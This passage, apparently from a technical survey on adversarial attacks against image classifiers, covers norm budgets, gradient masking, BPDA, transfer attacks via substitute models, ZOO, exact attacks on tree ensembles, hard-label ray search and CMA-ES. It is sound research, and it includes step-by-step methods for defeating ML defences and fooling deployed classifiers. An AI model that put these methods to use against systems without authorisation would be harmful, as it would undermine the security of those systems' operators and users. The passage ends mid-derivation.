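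A published ε should come with its norm, pixel scale and preprocessing. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) makes users responsible for reporting their preprocessing in enough detail for others to compare results. However, its sample sentence for a benchmark report gives only "eps of 0.3", with no norm or pixel scale. The paper also prints the FGSM formula without the sign function. Taken literally, that formula multiplies ε by the gradient itself, so the size of the perturbation would depend on the gradient and ε would not be a budget.

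### Comparing budgets across norms

For any perturbation of n values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

An L-infinity budget of ε permits an L2 length of up to ε√n, where n is the number of values in the image. A perturbation reaches this limit when it changes every value by ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 permits an L2 length of up to √3072 × 8/255 = 1.74. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, which raises the limit to 12.2 for the same change per pixel. To keep the average change per pixel constant, an L2 budget has to grow with √n, so 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet.

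The three usual CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different things:

| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest L2 length | Largest L1 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1, 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

The last row accounts for the pixel range, which prevents an L1 attacker from changing a single value by 12. The longest possible perturbation instead flips 12 values from one end of the range to the other.

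None of these sets contains another, so robustness under one budget doesn't imply robustness under another. A classifier that resists every L2 perturbation of length 0.5 is guaranteed to resist L-infinity perturbations only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Conversely, a classifier that resists every L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 is guaranteed to resist L2 perturbations only up to length 0.031.

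The maximum length of 1.74 also overstates how strong an L-infinity attack is compared with an L2 attack. For an input gradient g, the linearised gains of ε‖g‖₁ under L-infinity and r‖g‖₂ under an L2 budget of r are equal when

$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}$$

If the entries of the gradient g follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio r is about 0.8√n, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 matches an L2 budget of about 1.39. If a few pixels dominate the gradient, r is smaller, because an L2 attacker can concentrate the perturbation on those pixels, while an L-infinity budget caps the change to each one. The conversion between the norms therefore varies with the classifier and the image.

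Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only for L-infinity robustness at 0.3, a budget that allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 8.4. When they tested it with L2 attacks, it kept "quite good accuracy" even at a length of 4.5, enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. But those attacks used PGD, which the thresholds in the network's first layer can make less effective, so some of the apparent L2 robustness may be a failure of the attack.

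### Rounding to 8 bits

Attacks usually compute in floating-point numbers, while an ordinary image file stores whole levels from 0 to 255. Papernot and colleagues note that a perturbation can fool a model that takes 32-bit inputs and still be too small for an 8-bit image to represent. If a system accepts image files, the perturbed image must still fool the model after its pixel values are rounded to whole levels.

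If the original image came from an 8-bit file, rounding to the nearest level removes any change of less than half a level and enlarges any change between half a level and one level to a full level. This slightly qualifies the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that storage discards everything below 1/255.

If the budget is a whole number of levels, rounding the adversarial image to 8-bit values cannot take it over the budget. With ε = 8/255, plain FGSM moves each pixel by exactly 8 levels, unless the pixel reaches its limit first or has a gradient of zero, so rounding changes nothing. PGD with steps of 2/255 also stays on whole levels if it starts from the original image. A random start produces fractional levels, but rounding still cannot move a pixel more than 8 levels from its original value. With ε = 0.031, the budget is about 7.9 levels, so a pixel changed by the full amount rounds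 to a change of 8, slightly over the limit. To stay within that budget after rounding, an attacker has to stop at 7.

L2 perturbations are more vulnerable to rounding because they can consist of small changes spread over many values. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image changes each value by 0.33 levels, and rounding erases all of it. On CIFAR-10, the same perturbation length changes each value by 2.3 levels, so most of the perturbation survives. If the rounding errors on CIFAR-10 are uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5 levels, their combined L2 length is about 0.06. An error of that size can be enough to undo a minimum-norm attack, because the attack stops just past the decision boundary.

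Kim's library can return adversarial images as integers. With any software, the reliable procedure is to round the image, then measure the perturbation and classify the image again.

### Do norm budgets track what people see?

The standard for an attack could be that the change is invisible, or only that the image's correct label stays the same. Papernot and colleagues require only that a person have no difficulty with the altered image, and add that in many cases people may not notice any change. The two standards imply different budgets, though researchers often conflate them.

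On MNIST, Inkawhich judges that the perturbations start to become evident at ε = 0.15 and are quite evident at 0.3, though the digits are still readable in every example shown. This is one person's reading of a few dozen images, not an experiment with viewers. If that judgement is right, the usual MNIST budget allows clearly visible changes, and most of the accuracy this classifier loses to FGSM is lost after people can see the change, since accuracy is still 71% at 0.15. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 therefore makes sense only as a limit within which the image still shows the same digit.

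Even that justification is weaker under a different norm. Mądry and colleagues showed MNIST digits with L2 perturbations of length 4.5 and conceded that the changes were large enough to confuse people. They had chosen their set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. They called the L-infinity ball a natural starting point and left better measures to future research.

The main objection to norms is that they ignore where a change falls and what it looks like. On a 224×224 photograph, changing every value by 8 levels has an L2 length of 12.2, and turning a black 7×7 patch white has nearly the same length, 12.1. The first might be a slight brightening that nobody notices, while the second is an obvious white square, and neither changes what the photograph shows. Norms are an even worse measure of small shifts. If a 32×32 colour image is black on the left and white on the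 right, moving the boundary by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other. That change has an L2 length of 9.8 and an L-infinity norm of 1, far outside any usual budget, yet a viewer would barely see it.

Those examples show that norm balls leave out many harmless changes, but not that they contain harmful ones, which would be a more serious problem for anyone using them to test a classifier. At 8/255 or below, most photographs keep their meaning under any perturbation, so a misclassification within the budget is usually a real error by the classifier. This is less certain for MNIST at 0.3, and even less so for a small or ambiguous image that people already find hard to label. Passing the test proves much less, because an attacker outside the laboratory can ignore the norm and shift the image, rotate it or paste something onto it.

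## Classifiers whose gradient is missing or misleading (2016–2019)

FGSM and PGD both need an input gradient that points towards a higher loss. An attacker can lack one for four reasons:

- **The model is differentiable but hidden.** An online image classifier may be an ordinary neural network, but its users only see the answers.
- **The model is piecewise constant.** A decision tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold and outputs the number stored at the leaf it reaches, so small changes usually do nothing. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training examples, also change their answer only at boundaries. So do networks of hard-threshold units, which output either 0 or 1.
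- **A preprocessing step has no useful derivative.** Rounding pixels to fewer levels and JPEG compression both block the gradient, even if the network behind them is differentiable.
- **The gradient exists but misleads.** After catastrophic overfitting, for example, the FGSM step no longer points anywhere useful.

A ReLU network causes little trouble for gradient attacks, although the ReLU isn't differentiable at zero. Its output doesn't jump there, software picks a value for the derivative, and an attack rarely lands exactly on that point. A decision tree is also differentiable almost everywhere, but its derivative is zero at those points, so it gives a gradient attack no direction to follow.

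### Why FGSM and PGD stand still

A decision tree might classify an image using two pixels, a and b. It outputs +2 if a is at least 0.6. Otherwise it outputs +1 if b is at least 0.8, and −2 if not. The sign of the output decides the class. An image with a = b = 0.5 scores −2, and raising a by 0.1 would change its class.

The gradient at that image is (0, 0), so FGSM returns the original image whatever the budget. PGD begins with a random jump, but the gradient is zero there too, so each restart is just one random guess. With ε = 0.15, one start in six puts a at 0.6 or above. If ten pixels each had to cross such a threshold, about one start in 60 million would succeed.

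Hard-threshold units have the same effect inside a network. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along each path from output to input, so a single zero derivative makes that path's contribution to the gradient zero. This affects both binarised networks, whose activations take only two values, and spiking networks, whose units fire when their accumulated input passes a threshold.

### Seven of nine defences

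Some defences work only by gradient masking. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the example of replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a narrower term, "obfuscated gradients", for defences whose design necessarily causes masking. They distinguished three forms:

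- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop before classifying.

They then examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that all nine were robust to white-box attacks.

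| Defence | Obfuscation | Data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
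| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The L-infinity budget was 0.031 for most of these defences but 0.015 for cascade training. The attacks on the input transformations and Defense-GAN used the L2 norm. The scores are for each defence without any adversarial training its designers had added.

The two surviving defences were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for them. Local intrinsic dimensionality, which detects adversarial examples by their distances to neighbouring inputs, is an odd member of the other group. It missed high-confidence examples made by an attacker who ignored the detector, which shows that it doesn't work but gives little evidence about its gradients.

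Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest match and alters these images, so the attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Much of the measured robustness apparently came from this imperfect search.

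To break randomised defences, attackers needed only a better estimate of the gradient. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in each layer, and its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients from ten random runs at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. They also had to fix a numerical instability, and their attack then reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

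Random resizing and padding, a defense that alters each image before classification, has about 12,500 possible patterns per image. Its designers called an attack over many patterns "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of patterns, left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Sampling new patterns at each step of the attack reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

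### BPDA: a different function on the way back

Shattered gradients called for a new method, which Athalye and colleagues named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let the defended classifier be f(r(x)), where r is the preprocessing and f is a differentiable network. The attack goes as follows:

1. Run the image through the real r and then f, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate through f, with its derivatives evaluated at r(x).
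3. At r, use the derivative of a smooth function that resembles r.
4. Change the original image x by a PGD step, project it, and start again.

If r(x) is close to x, as with JPEG compression or mild rounding, the smooth function can be the identity. Its derivative is 1, so the gradient passes through unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(r(x)),y\big)\approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=r(x)}$$

Suppose r rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.2, and the loss rises at rate 3 with the rounded value. A pixel at 0.52 rounds to 0.6. The true derivative of the loss with respect to the original pixel is 0, so PGD without BPDA would never move the pixel from 0.52. BPDA uses a derivative of 3 instead. Steps of 0.05 take the pixel to 0.57, 0.62 and 0.67, all of which still round to 0.6. The fourth step takes it to 0.72, which rounds to 0.8, and the loss rises by 0.6.

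The substitution belongs only on the backward pass. If the attacker also replaces r on the forward pass, the attack optimises against a different classifier from the one it is meant to fool. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing r on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to "purify" images, and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

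Thermometer encoding turns a pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For threshold k out of l levels, the attack used

$$\hat\tau_k(x)=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

on the backward pass. (The paper says that rounding this value down gives the encoding, but 0.66 − 0.1 would then become 0. Rounding up gives the right answer.) The designers had reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these to 0% and 30%. The second figure is below the 47% for PGD training without the encoding, probably because the designers had trained against a weaker attack.

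BPDA applies when the attacker has white-box access, can closely approximate the step whose gradient is missing or misleading with a smooth function, and can get useful gradients from the rest of the classifier. It usually needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each of its gradients is slightly wrong. When the smooth function is the identity, BPDA corresponds to the straight-through estimator, which is used to train networks with hard thresholds, so this version is natural to try on binarised networks. BPDA is much less convenient for decision trees, because every test in the tree would need a smooth replacement, leaving so little of the original that the attacker would more or less be attacking a different model.

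### Attacking a substitute instead

Attacking a different model can work, because adversarial examples often transfer. Papernot and colleagues built the different model by querying the target, and they needed only its labels:

1. Collect a few representative inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a substitute network on the answers.
3. For each input x with label y, add a new input, x + λ sign(∂F_y/∂x), where F_y is the substitute's output for class y.
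4. Label the new inputs, retrain, and repeat.

The third step places new inputs along directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where extra labels should be most informative. Random noise did not work for this purpose. Each round doubles the training set, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.

The first target was an MNIST classifier with 94.97% accuracy, hosted by the company MetaMind. The researchers knew nothing about its design. FGSM examples made on the substitute with ε = 0.3 fooled it 84.24% of the time. When the researchers started from digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute labelled only 67% of MNIST test images correctly, but its examples still fooled the target 78.72% of the time.

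Substitute models also get around masked gradients. Defensive distillation trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, which flattens its output around the training images. FGSM failed when applied directly to distilled networks, but examples made on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every setting tested. A network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 was also more vulnerable to the transferred attack, which fooled it 71% of the time at ε = 0.4, compared with 43% for the direct attack.

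Papernot and colleagues concluded that training with larger perturbations, at ε = 0.3, prevents the transfer attack, since only 1.3% of transferred examples succeeded at that budget. But both of their attacks used FGSM, so the network may still have been vulnerable to attacks that take repeated steps.

The evidence that the attack works on piecewise-constant targets is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper says the attack generalises to decision trees, but for trees it reports only how often the substitute and the target agree on clean digits. Agreement never exceeded 63%, compared with 86% for the best substitute of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The successful attack on an Amazon model, with a 96.19% error rate after 800 queries, was on a multinomial logistic regression, which is differentiable. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tests transfer more directly, between new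 pairs of model types that include SVMs and decision trees.

### Finite differences and their price

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate its gradient without a substitute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this by changing one pixel at a time in both directions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with 1 at pixel value i and 0 elsewhere, and h = 0.0001. The loss is a version of the CW loss that uses log output probabilities, because the attacker can't see the logits. The logarithms matter because one class often has nearly all the probability.

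The estimate is accurate but expensive. Inception v3 takes 299×299 colour images, which have 268,203 values, so one full gradient costs 536,406 queries.

ZOO therefore estimates 128 derivatives at a time and updates only the corresponding input values, rather than computing the full gradient. For large images, it also searches for a 32×32 perturbation and enlarges it to fit, moving to finer grids if necessary. With a limit of 1,500 iterations, or about 384,000 queries, the attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. The average L2 perturbation was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. A deliberately hard targeted attack, which aimed to have a bagel classified as a grand piano, first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or 3.9 million queries.

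On small images, ZOO almost matched the white-box attack. It succeeded on every untargeted MNIST attempt, with a mean L2 perturbation of 1.50, compared with 1.48 for the white-box attack. Substitute attacks on the same network succeeded at most 41% of the time, compared with 84% on MetaMind's classifier. Transfer depends strongly on the target, but the comparison with ZOO also comes from a team promoting ZOO as the alternative.

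None of this works on a plateau. For the two-pixel tree, both queries around a = 0.5 return −2, so the estimated derivative is 0. If a is within 0.0001 of the threshold, the estimate can be as large as 20,000, which isn't much help either.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about targets that return only labels. A smooth network that accepts only 8-bit images can cause the problem too. A change of 0.0001 is about 0.03 pixel levels, so rounding makes the two queries identical.

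A larger h can reach past the plateau. With h = 0.2, the two queries around a = 0.5 return +2 and −2, so the estimated slope is 10. This no longer approximates the derivative at a = 0.5, but it gives the right direction.

### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

An attacker with white-box access to a single tree can read off its thresholds. Practical models are harder to attack because they add up the outputs of many trees, and a pixel change that helps the attacker in one tree may hurt in another. A random forest trains its trees separately on random samples of the data, while gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the ones before it.

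Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the minimum-norm attack into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the two-pixel tree, let p be 1 if a < 0.6 and 0 otherwise, let q do the same for b < 0.8, and let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ indicate which leaf is active, with outputs −2, +1 and +2. The smallest L1 perturbation solves

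$$\min\ 0.1(1-p)+0.3(1-q)$$

subject to

$$\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3=1,\qquad p=\ell_1+\ell_2,\qquad \ell_1\le q\le 1-\ell_2,\qquad -2\ell_1+\ell_2+2\ell_3\ge 0$$

The first three constraints make the active leaf agree with the tests, and the last one requires the class to change. The solution is p = 0 and q = 1, with an objective value of 0.1. In an ensemble, the last constraint sums over the leaves of all the trees. Tests on the same pixel must also be consistent, because a value below 0.3 is also below 0.6.

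This is exact because the output depends only on which interval between thresholds each pixel falls in. Within each interval, the attacker wants the value nearest the original, so there are finitely many possibilities, though the number can be enormous. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input makes an ensemble's output positive is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every ensemble.

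They tested the classifiers on telling a handwritten "2" from a "6". The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, comparable to those of a small neural network and an RBF SVM. But on 100 correctly classified digits, the tree models took the smallest perturbations to fool under all four norms.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the tree models, because the solver found the smallest perturbation that fools them, while the gradient attacks on the neural network and the SVM may have missed closer adversarial examples. But the tree models were also less robust than the linear classifiers, whose smallest perturbations were computed exactly. This result counts against the theory that adversarial examples come from excessive linearity, since tree ensembles are extremely non-linear.

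Kantchelian and colleagues also built a faster, approximate L0 attack, which repeatedly changes the single pixel that helps most. They used it to add adversarial digits with up to 28 changed pixels to each round of boosting, for a total of more than 11 million digits. The resulting model was the most robust to L0 attacks, and the exact solver was still running on it after a day, but it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees under L1, L2 and L-infinity.

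### Turning labels into distances

Cheng and colleagues found a way to follow a slope with hard-label access. The label is a step function of the image, but the distance to the nearest wrong label in a given direction is a number that an attacker can gradually reduce. For a direction θ, they define

$$D(\theta)=\min\big\{\lambda>0:\ \text{the label of } x+\lambda\,\theta/\|\theta\|_2 \text{ is wrong}\big\}$$

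In the two-pixel example, D is 0.1 if θ raises only a, and 0.3 if it raises only b. Turning gradually from the first direction to the second, D climbs to 0.32 and then falls to 0.3 without a jump, even though the tree's output jumps. The attack works like this:

1. Find a starting direction, for example towards an image of another class, and measure D with a coarse search along the line followed by a binary search.
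2. Add small random vectors to θ and measure D again for each one. The attack uses 20 of these vectors.
3. Estimate the gradient of D from the differences, and move θ against it.
4. Repeat, starting each new search near the previous distance to save queries.

They prove that this converges to a stationary point if D is smooth. Their plots for a neural network and a boosted tree model show a continuous D, but continuity isn't guaranteed. If the wrong labels occupy a small box, a ray that clips the corner stops there, while a ray turned very slightly misses the box and continues to a more distant boundary. Trees divide the input space into boxes, so jumps like this are likely. Even where D is continuous, it has kinks, like the one at 0.32 above, which their theorem for smooth functions doesn't cover. They say that a guarantee with a slower convergence rate extends to non-smooth D, provided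 D doesn't change too abruptly.

Cheng and colleagues successfully attacked gradient-boosted trees trained on MNIST, where the model had 98.09% accuracy, and on HIGGS, a two-class particle physics dataset.

| Data | Queries | Average L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.551 |

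On MNIST, most of the progress came in the first 5,000 queries. The white-box attack on a convolutional network needed an average perturbation of 0.99, so the trees were again easier to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues had shown this weakness in boosted trees three years earlier, although Cheng and colleagues say they are the first to uncover it. Cheng and colleagues' attack was new because it used only labels. Without an exact solution for these models to compare against, it isn't clear how much smaller the perturbations could have been.

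Their other comparison was with the Boundary Attack, a random walk along the decision boundary that also uses only labels. They claim their attack needs three to four times fewer queries, which is about right for untargeted attacks on MNIST. On ImageNet, the gain was a smaller perturbation at around 240,000 queries (3.11 instead of 3.77). In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack came slightly closer to the original images.

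Later work also searched over directions, but with fewer queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) needs only one query to find out whether a small turn increases or decreases D. The attacker turns slightly, keeps the distance fixed, and checks the label at the new point. If the label is still wrong, the boundary in that direction is no farther away. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) also tries to speed up the search, and attributes the difficulty to labels being informative only in a narrow region around the boundary.

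### What comparisons can still do

A search that only compares candidates can work without a derivative, a substitute model or a smooth replacement for the preprocessing, but only if the candidates are far enough apart to get different scores.

A large tree ensemble can have a clear slope at the scale of the perturbation budget even where ZOO's finite differences are zero, and a search that tries changes of that size can follow the slope. The boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues attacked had 1,000 trees of depth 4, so it had up to 15,000 threshold tests on 784 pixels, or about 19 per pixel. If the thresholds were evenly spread, a finite difference with h = 0.0001 would cross one about 0.4% of the time, while changing every pixel by 0.1 would cross around 1,500.

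BPDA is likely to need much less computation where it applies, since one backward pass gives a direction for every pixel. Comparing candidates is most useful when the attacker has no access to the model's internals, or when the whole model is piecewise constant. Randomised defences make these comparisons less reliable, because a worse candidate can score better by chance. Averaging ten runs per candidate reduces the noise but takes ten times as many queries.

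Ties are a harder problem for an evolution strategy such as CMA-ES, which ranks a batch of candidates by score and moves towards the better ones. It can ignore the size of the differences between scores, but it can't rank the candidates if the target returns only labels and every candidate still gets the correct one. The attacker then has to start from an image that is already misclassified, or compare distances to the decision boundary, as Cheng and colleagues did.

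## How an evolution strategy searches without derivatives: CMA-ES

An evolution strategy draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, scores them, moves the distribution towards the better ones and draws again. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also learns the distribution's shape from the steps that succeeded. In an attack, each candidate is a perturbation, and scoring it takes one query to the classifier.

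### From random mutation to a learned distribution

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed the first evolution strategies in the 1960s. The simplest one keeps a single solution, adds random noise to all its variables, and accepts the result if it is at least as good. If the noise is too large, nearly every change makes the solution worse, and if it is too small, the improvements are tiny. Rechenberg's one-fifth rule increases the noise when more than a fifth of the attempts succeed and reduces it when fewer do.

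A single noise size works badly when the score changes much faster in some directions than in others. Giving each variable its own noise size helps only if the steep directions line up with the variables. Covariance matrix adaptation, which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier proposed in 1996 and described in full in 2001, uses a matrix that can stretch the noise along any direction, including one that changes a thousand pixels together. In 2003 Hansen and two colleagues added a way to update the matrix from the whole batch instead of only the path of its average.

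This section describes the version of CMA-ES in Hansen's *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016). Hansen's notation reuses some letters from earlier sections. Here, μ is a number of candidates, and y and z are random steps rather than labels and logits.

### One generation

The search distribution has a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which starts as the identity matrix I. The algorithm also keeps two running sums of past steps, called evolution paths, which start at zero.

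Each generation begins by drawing λ candidates. For candidate k, the algorithm draws a vector $z_k$ of n independent standard normal numbers and computes

$$y_k = BD\,z_k,\qquad x_k = m+\sigma y_k$$

The columns of $B$ point along the axes of an ellipsoid, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the lengths of those axes. Because $C = BD^2B^\top$, the vector $y_k$ has covariance $C$, and $x_k$ follows the distribution $m + \sigma N(0, C)$.

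The algorithm then scores the candidates and sorts them from best to worst. Hansen minimises a function, so an attacker who wants to maximise the loss sorts in the opposite order. The subscript i:λ marks the i-th best candidate.

Next comes recombination, which moves the mean to a weighted average of the μ best candidates:

$$\langle y\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i\,y_{i:\lambda},\qquad m\leftarrow m+\sigma\langle y\rangle$$

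The weights are positive, sum to 1 and decrease with rank. The quantity $\mu_{\text{eff}}=1/\sum_{i\le\mu} w_i^2$ measures how many equally weighted candidates would average out the noise just as well.

To set the step size, the algorithm adds the latest move to a path $p_\sigma$ and compares the path's length with the length that random selection would produce:

$$p_\sigma\leftarrow r_\sigma\,p_\sigma+\sqrt{(1-r_\sigma^2)\,\mu_{\text{eff}}}\;C^{-1/2}\langle y\rangle,\qquad r_\sigma=1-c_\sigma$$

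$$\sigma\leftarrow\sigma\exp\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\|p_\sigma\|}{\mathbb E\|N(0,I)\|}-1\right)\right)$$

Three unit steps in the same direction cover a distance of 3, and one longer step could have replaced them, so σ should grow. If the steps keep reversing, they cancel, so σ should shrink. Three unit steps at right angles to each other cover √3, about the same distance as unrelated steps would, so σ can stay as it is. The factor $C^{-1/2}=BD^{-1}B^\top$ removes the stretch that C put into the steps, which makes distances comparable in every direction.

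The last update changes the shape of the distribution, with a second path $p_c$:

$$p_c\leftarrow r_c\,p_c+h_\sigma\sqrt{(1-r_c^2)\,\mu_{\text{eff}}}\;\langle y\rangle,\qquad r_c=1-c_c$$

$$C\leftarrow\Big(1-c_1-c_\mu\sum_{j=1}^{\lambda} w_j\Big)C+c_1\,p_cp_c^\top+c_\mu\sum_{i=1}^{\lambda}w_i^\circ\,y_{i:\lambda}\,y_{i:\lambda}^\top$$

The term with $c_1$ is the rank-one update, which stretches the distribution along the path that the mean has followed. The term with $c_\mu$ is the rank-μ update, which stretches it along the steps of the best candidates. The path depends on the signs of the steps, which the rank-μ update loses because $yy^\top$ is the same for y and −y. Two moves of (1, 1) would contribute the same to the rank-μ sum as a move of (1, 1) followed by its reverse, but the first pair builds up a long path and the second pair nearly cancels.

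The switch $h_\sigma$ is normally 1. It becomes 0 when $p_\sigma$ is very long, which usually means that σ is far too small, and it then stops C from stretching quickly to compensate. (In that case Hansen also adds $c_1c_c(2-c_c)C$ to make up for some lost variance.)

Since 2016 the default settings have also given negative weights to the worse half of the batch, but only when updating C. These weights reduce the variance along the worse steps. Each negative $w_i$ is multiplied by $n/\|C^{-1/2}y_{i:\lambda}\|^2$ to give $w_i^\circ$, which stops an unusually long bad step from removing too much variance. For positive weights, $w_i^\circ = w_i$.

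### Default settings

All the constants are calculated from n, the number of variables. The table gives Hansen's formulas and their values for a 10-variable problem and for a CIFAR-10 image.

| Setting | Default | n = 10 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, λ | $4+\lfloor 3\ln n\rfloor$ | 10 | 28 |
| Selected candidates, μ | $\lfloor\lambda/2\rfloor$ | 5 | 14 |
| Raw weights, before scaling | $\ln\frac{\lambda+1}{2}-\ln i$ | | |
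| $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ | $1/\sum_{i\le\mu} w_i^2$ | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| $c_\sigma$ | $\frac{\mu_{\text{eff}}+2}{n+\mu_{\text{eff}}+5}$ | 0.28 | 0.0033 |
| $d_\sigma$ | $1+2\max\big(0,\sqrt{\tfrac{\mu_{\text{eff}}-1}{n+1}}-1\big)+c_\sigma$ | 1.28 | 1.003 |
| $c_c$ | $\frac{4+\mu_{\text{eff}}/n}{n+4+2\mu_{\text{eff}}/n}$ | 0.30 | 0.0013 |
| $c_1$ | $\frac{2}{(n+1.3)^2+\mu_{\text{eff}}}$ | 0.015 | 0.0000002 |
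| $c_\mu$ | $\min\big(1-c_1,\ \tfrac{2(\mu_{\text{eff}}-2+1/\mu_{\text{eff}})}{(n+2)^2+\mu_{\text{eff}}}\big)$ | 0.020 | 0.0000013 |

The algorithm scales the positive weights so that they sum to 1. With 28 candidates, the best one gets 22% of the weight, the second 16% and the fourteenth 0.3%. The negative weights usually sum to $-(1+c_1/c_\mu)$, which makes the factor in front of C equal to 1, so the old matrix does not decay.

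The user has to choose only the starting mean and step size. If the best value of each variable should lie between a and b, Hansen suggests σ = 0.3(b − a). For a perturbation between −ε and ε, this gives σ = 0.6ε. He advises against changing the other defaults, except to increase λ or to lower the two learning rates for C when scores are noisy.

At n = 3,072, the starting step size matters more than in small problems. The path $p_\sigma$ accumulates steps over roughly $1/c_\sigma$, or 305, generations, which take about 8,500 queries, so an attack limited to 10,000 queries has little opportunity to correct a bad choice.

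### A worked update

Suppose the goal is to maximise x₁ + x₂, starting from m = (0, 0), σ = 1 and C = I. With four candidates, two selected, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, one generation might draw these points:

| Candidate | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2/3 |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | 1/3 |
| (−1, 0.2) | −0.8 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.8) | −1.3 | 0 |

The new mean is

$$m=\tfrac23(1,\,1)+\tfrac13(0.5,\,-1)=(0.833,\,0.333)$$

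With a learning rate of 0.2, the rank-μ update gives

$$C=0.8\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}+0.2\left(\tfrac23\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}+\tfrac13\begin{bmatrix}0.25&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{bmatrix}\right)=\begin{bmatrix}0.95&0.10\\0.10&1.00\end{bmatrix}$$

This leaves out the evolution paths, the negative weights and the change in σ. Because the off-diagonal entry is positive, the next batch will tend to move both variables in the same direction. Without computing a slope, the algorithm has raised the variance along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the steepest way up, from 1 to 1.075 and lowered the variance perpendicular to it to 0.875.

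This update measures steps from the old mean, (0, 0). Some related algorithms instead measure the spread of the selected points around their own average, the new mean, and Hansen shows why this is dangerous. In the example, the weighted variance of the selected points along (1, 1) is 1.375 around the old mean but 0.69 around the new mean. An algorithm using the smaller value would narrow its search in the direction it should be moving and could stall on a plain slope.

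### Sampling across a jump

A derivative describes how a function changes within an arbitrarily small distance of a point. CMA-ES samples candidates over a distance set by the step size σ, so it can find a change that the derivative misses.

Take a score that is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, as in a decision tree, and put the mean 0.05 below the threshold. The derivative there is zero. If the samples have a standard deviation s of 0.1, however, 31% of them land on the other side. The average score over the samples is

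$$J(m)=\Phi\left(\frac{m-t}{s}\right)$$

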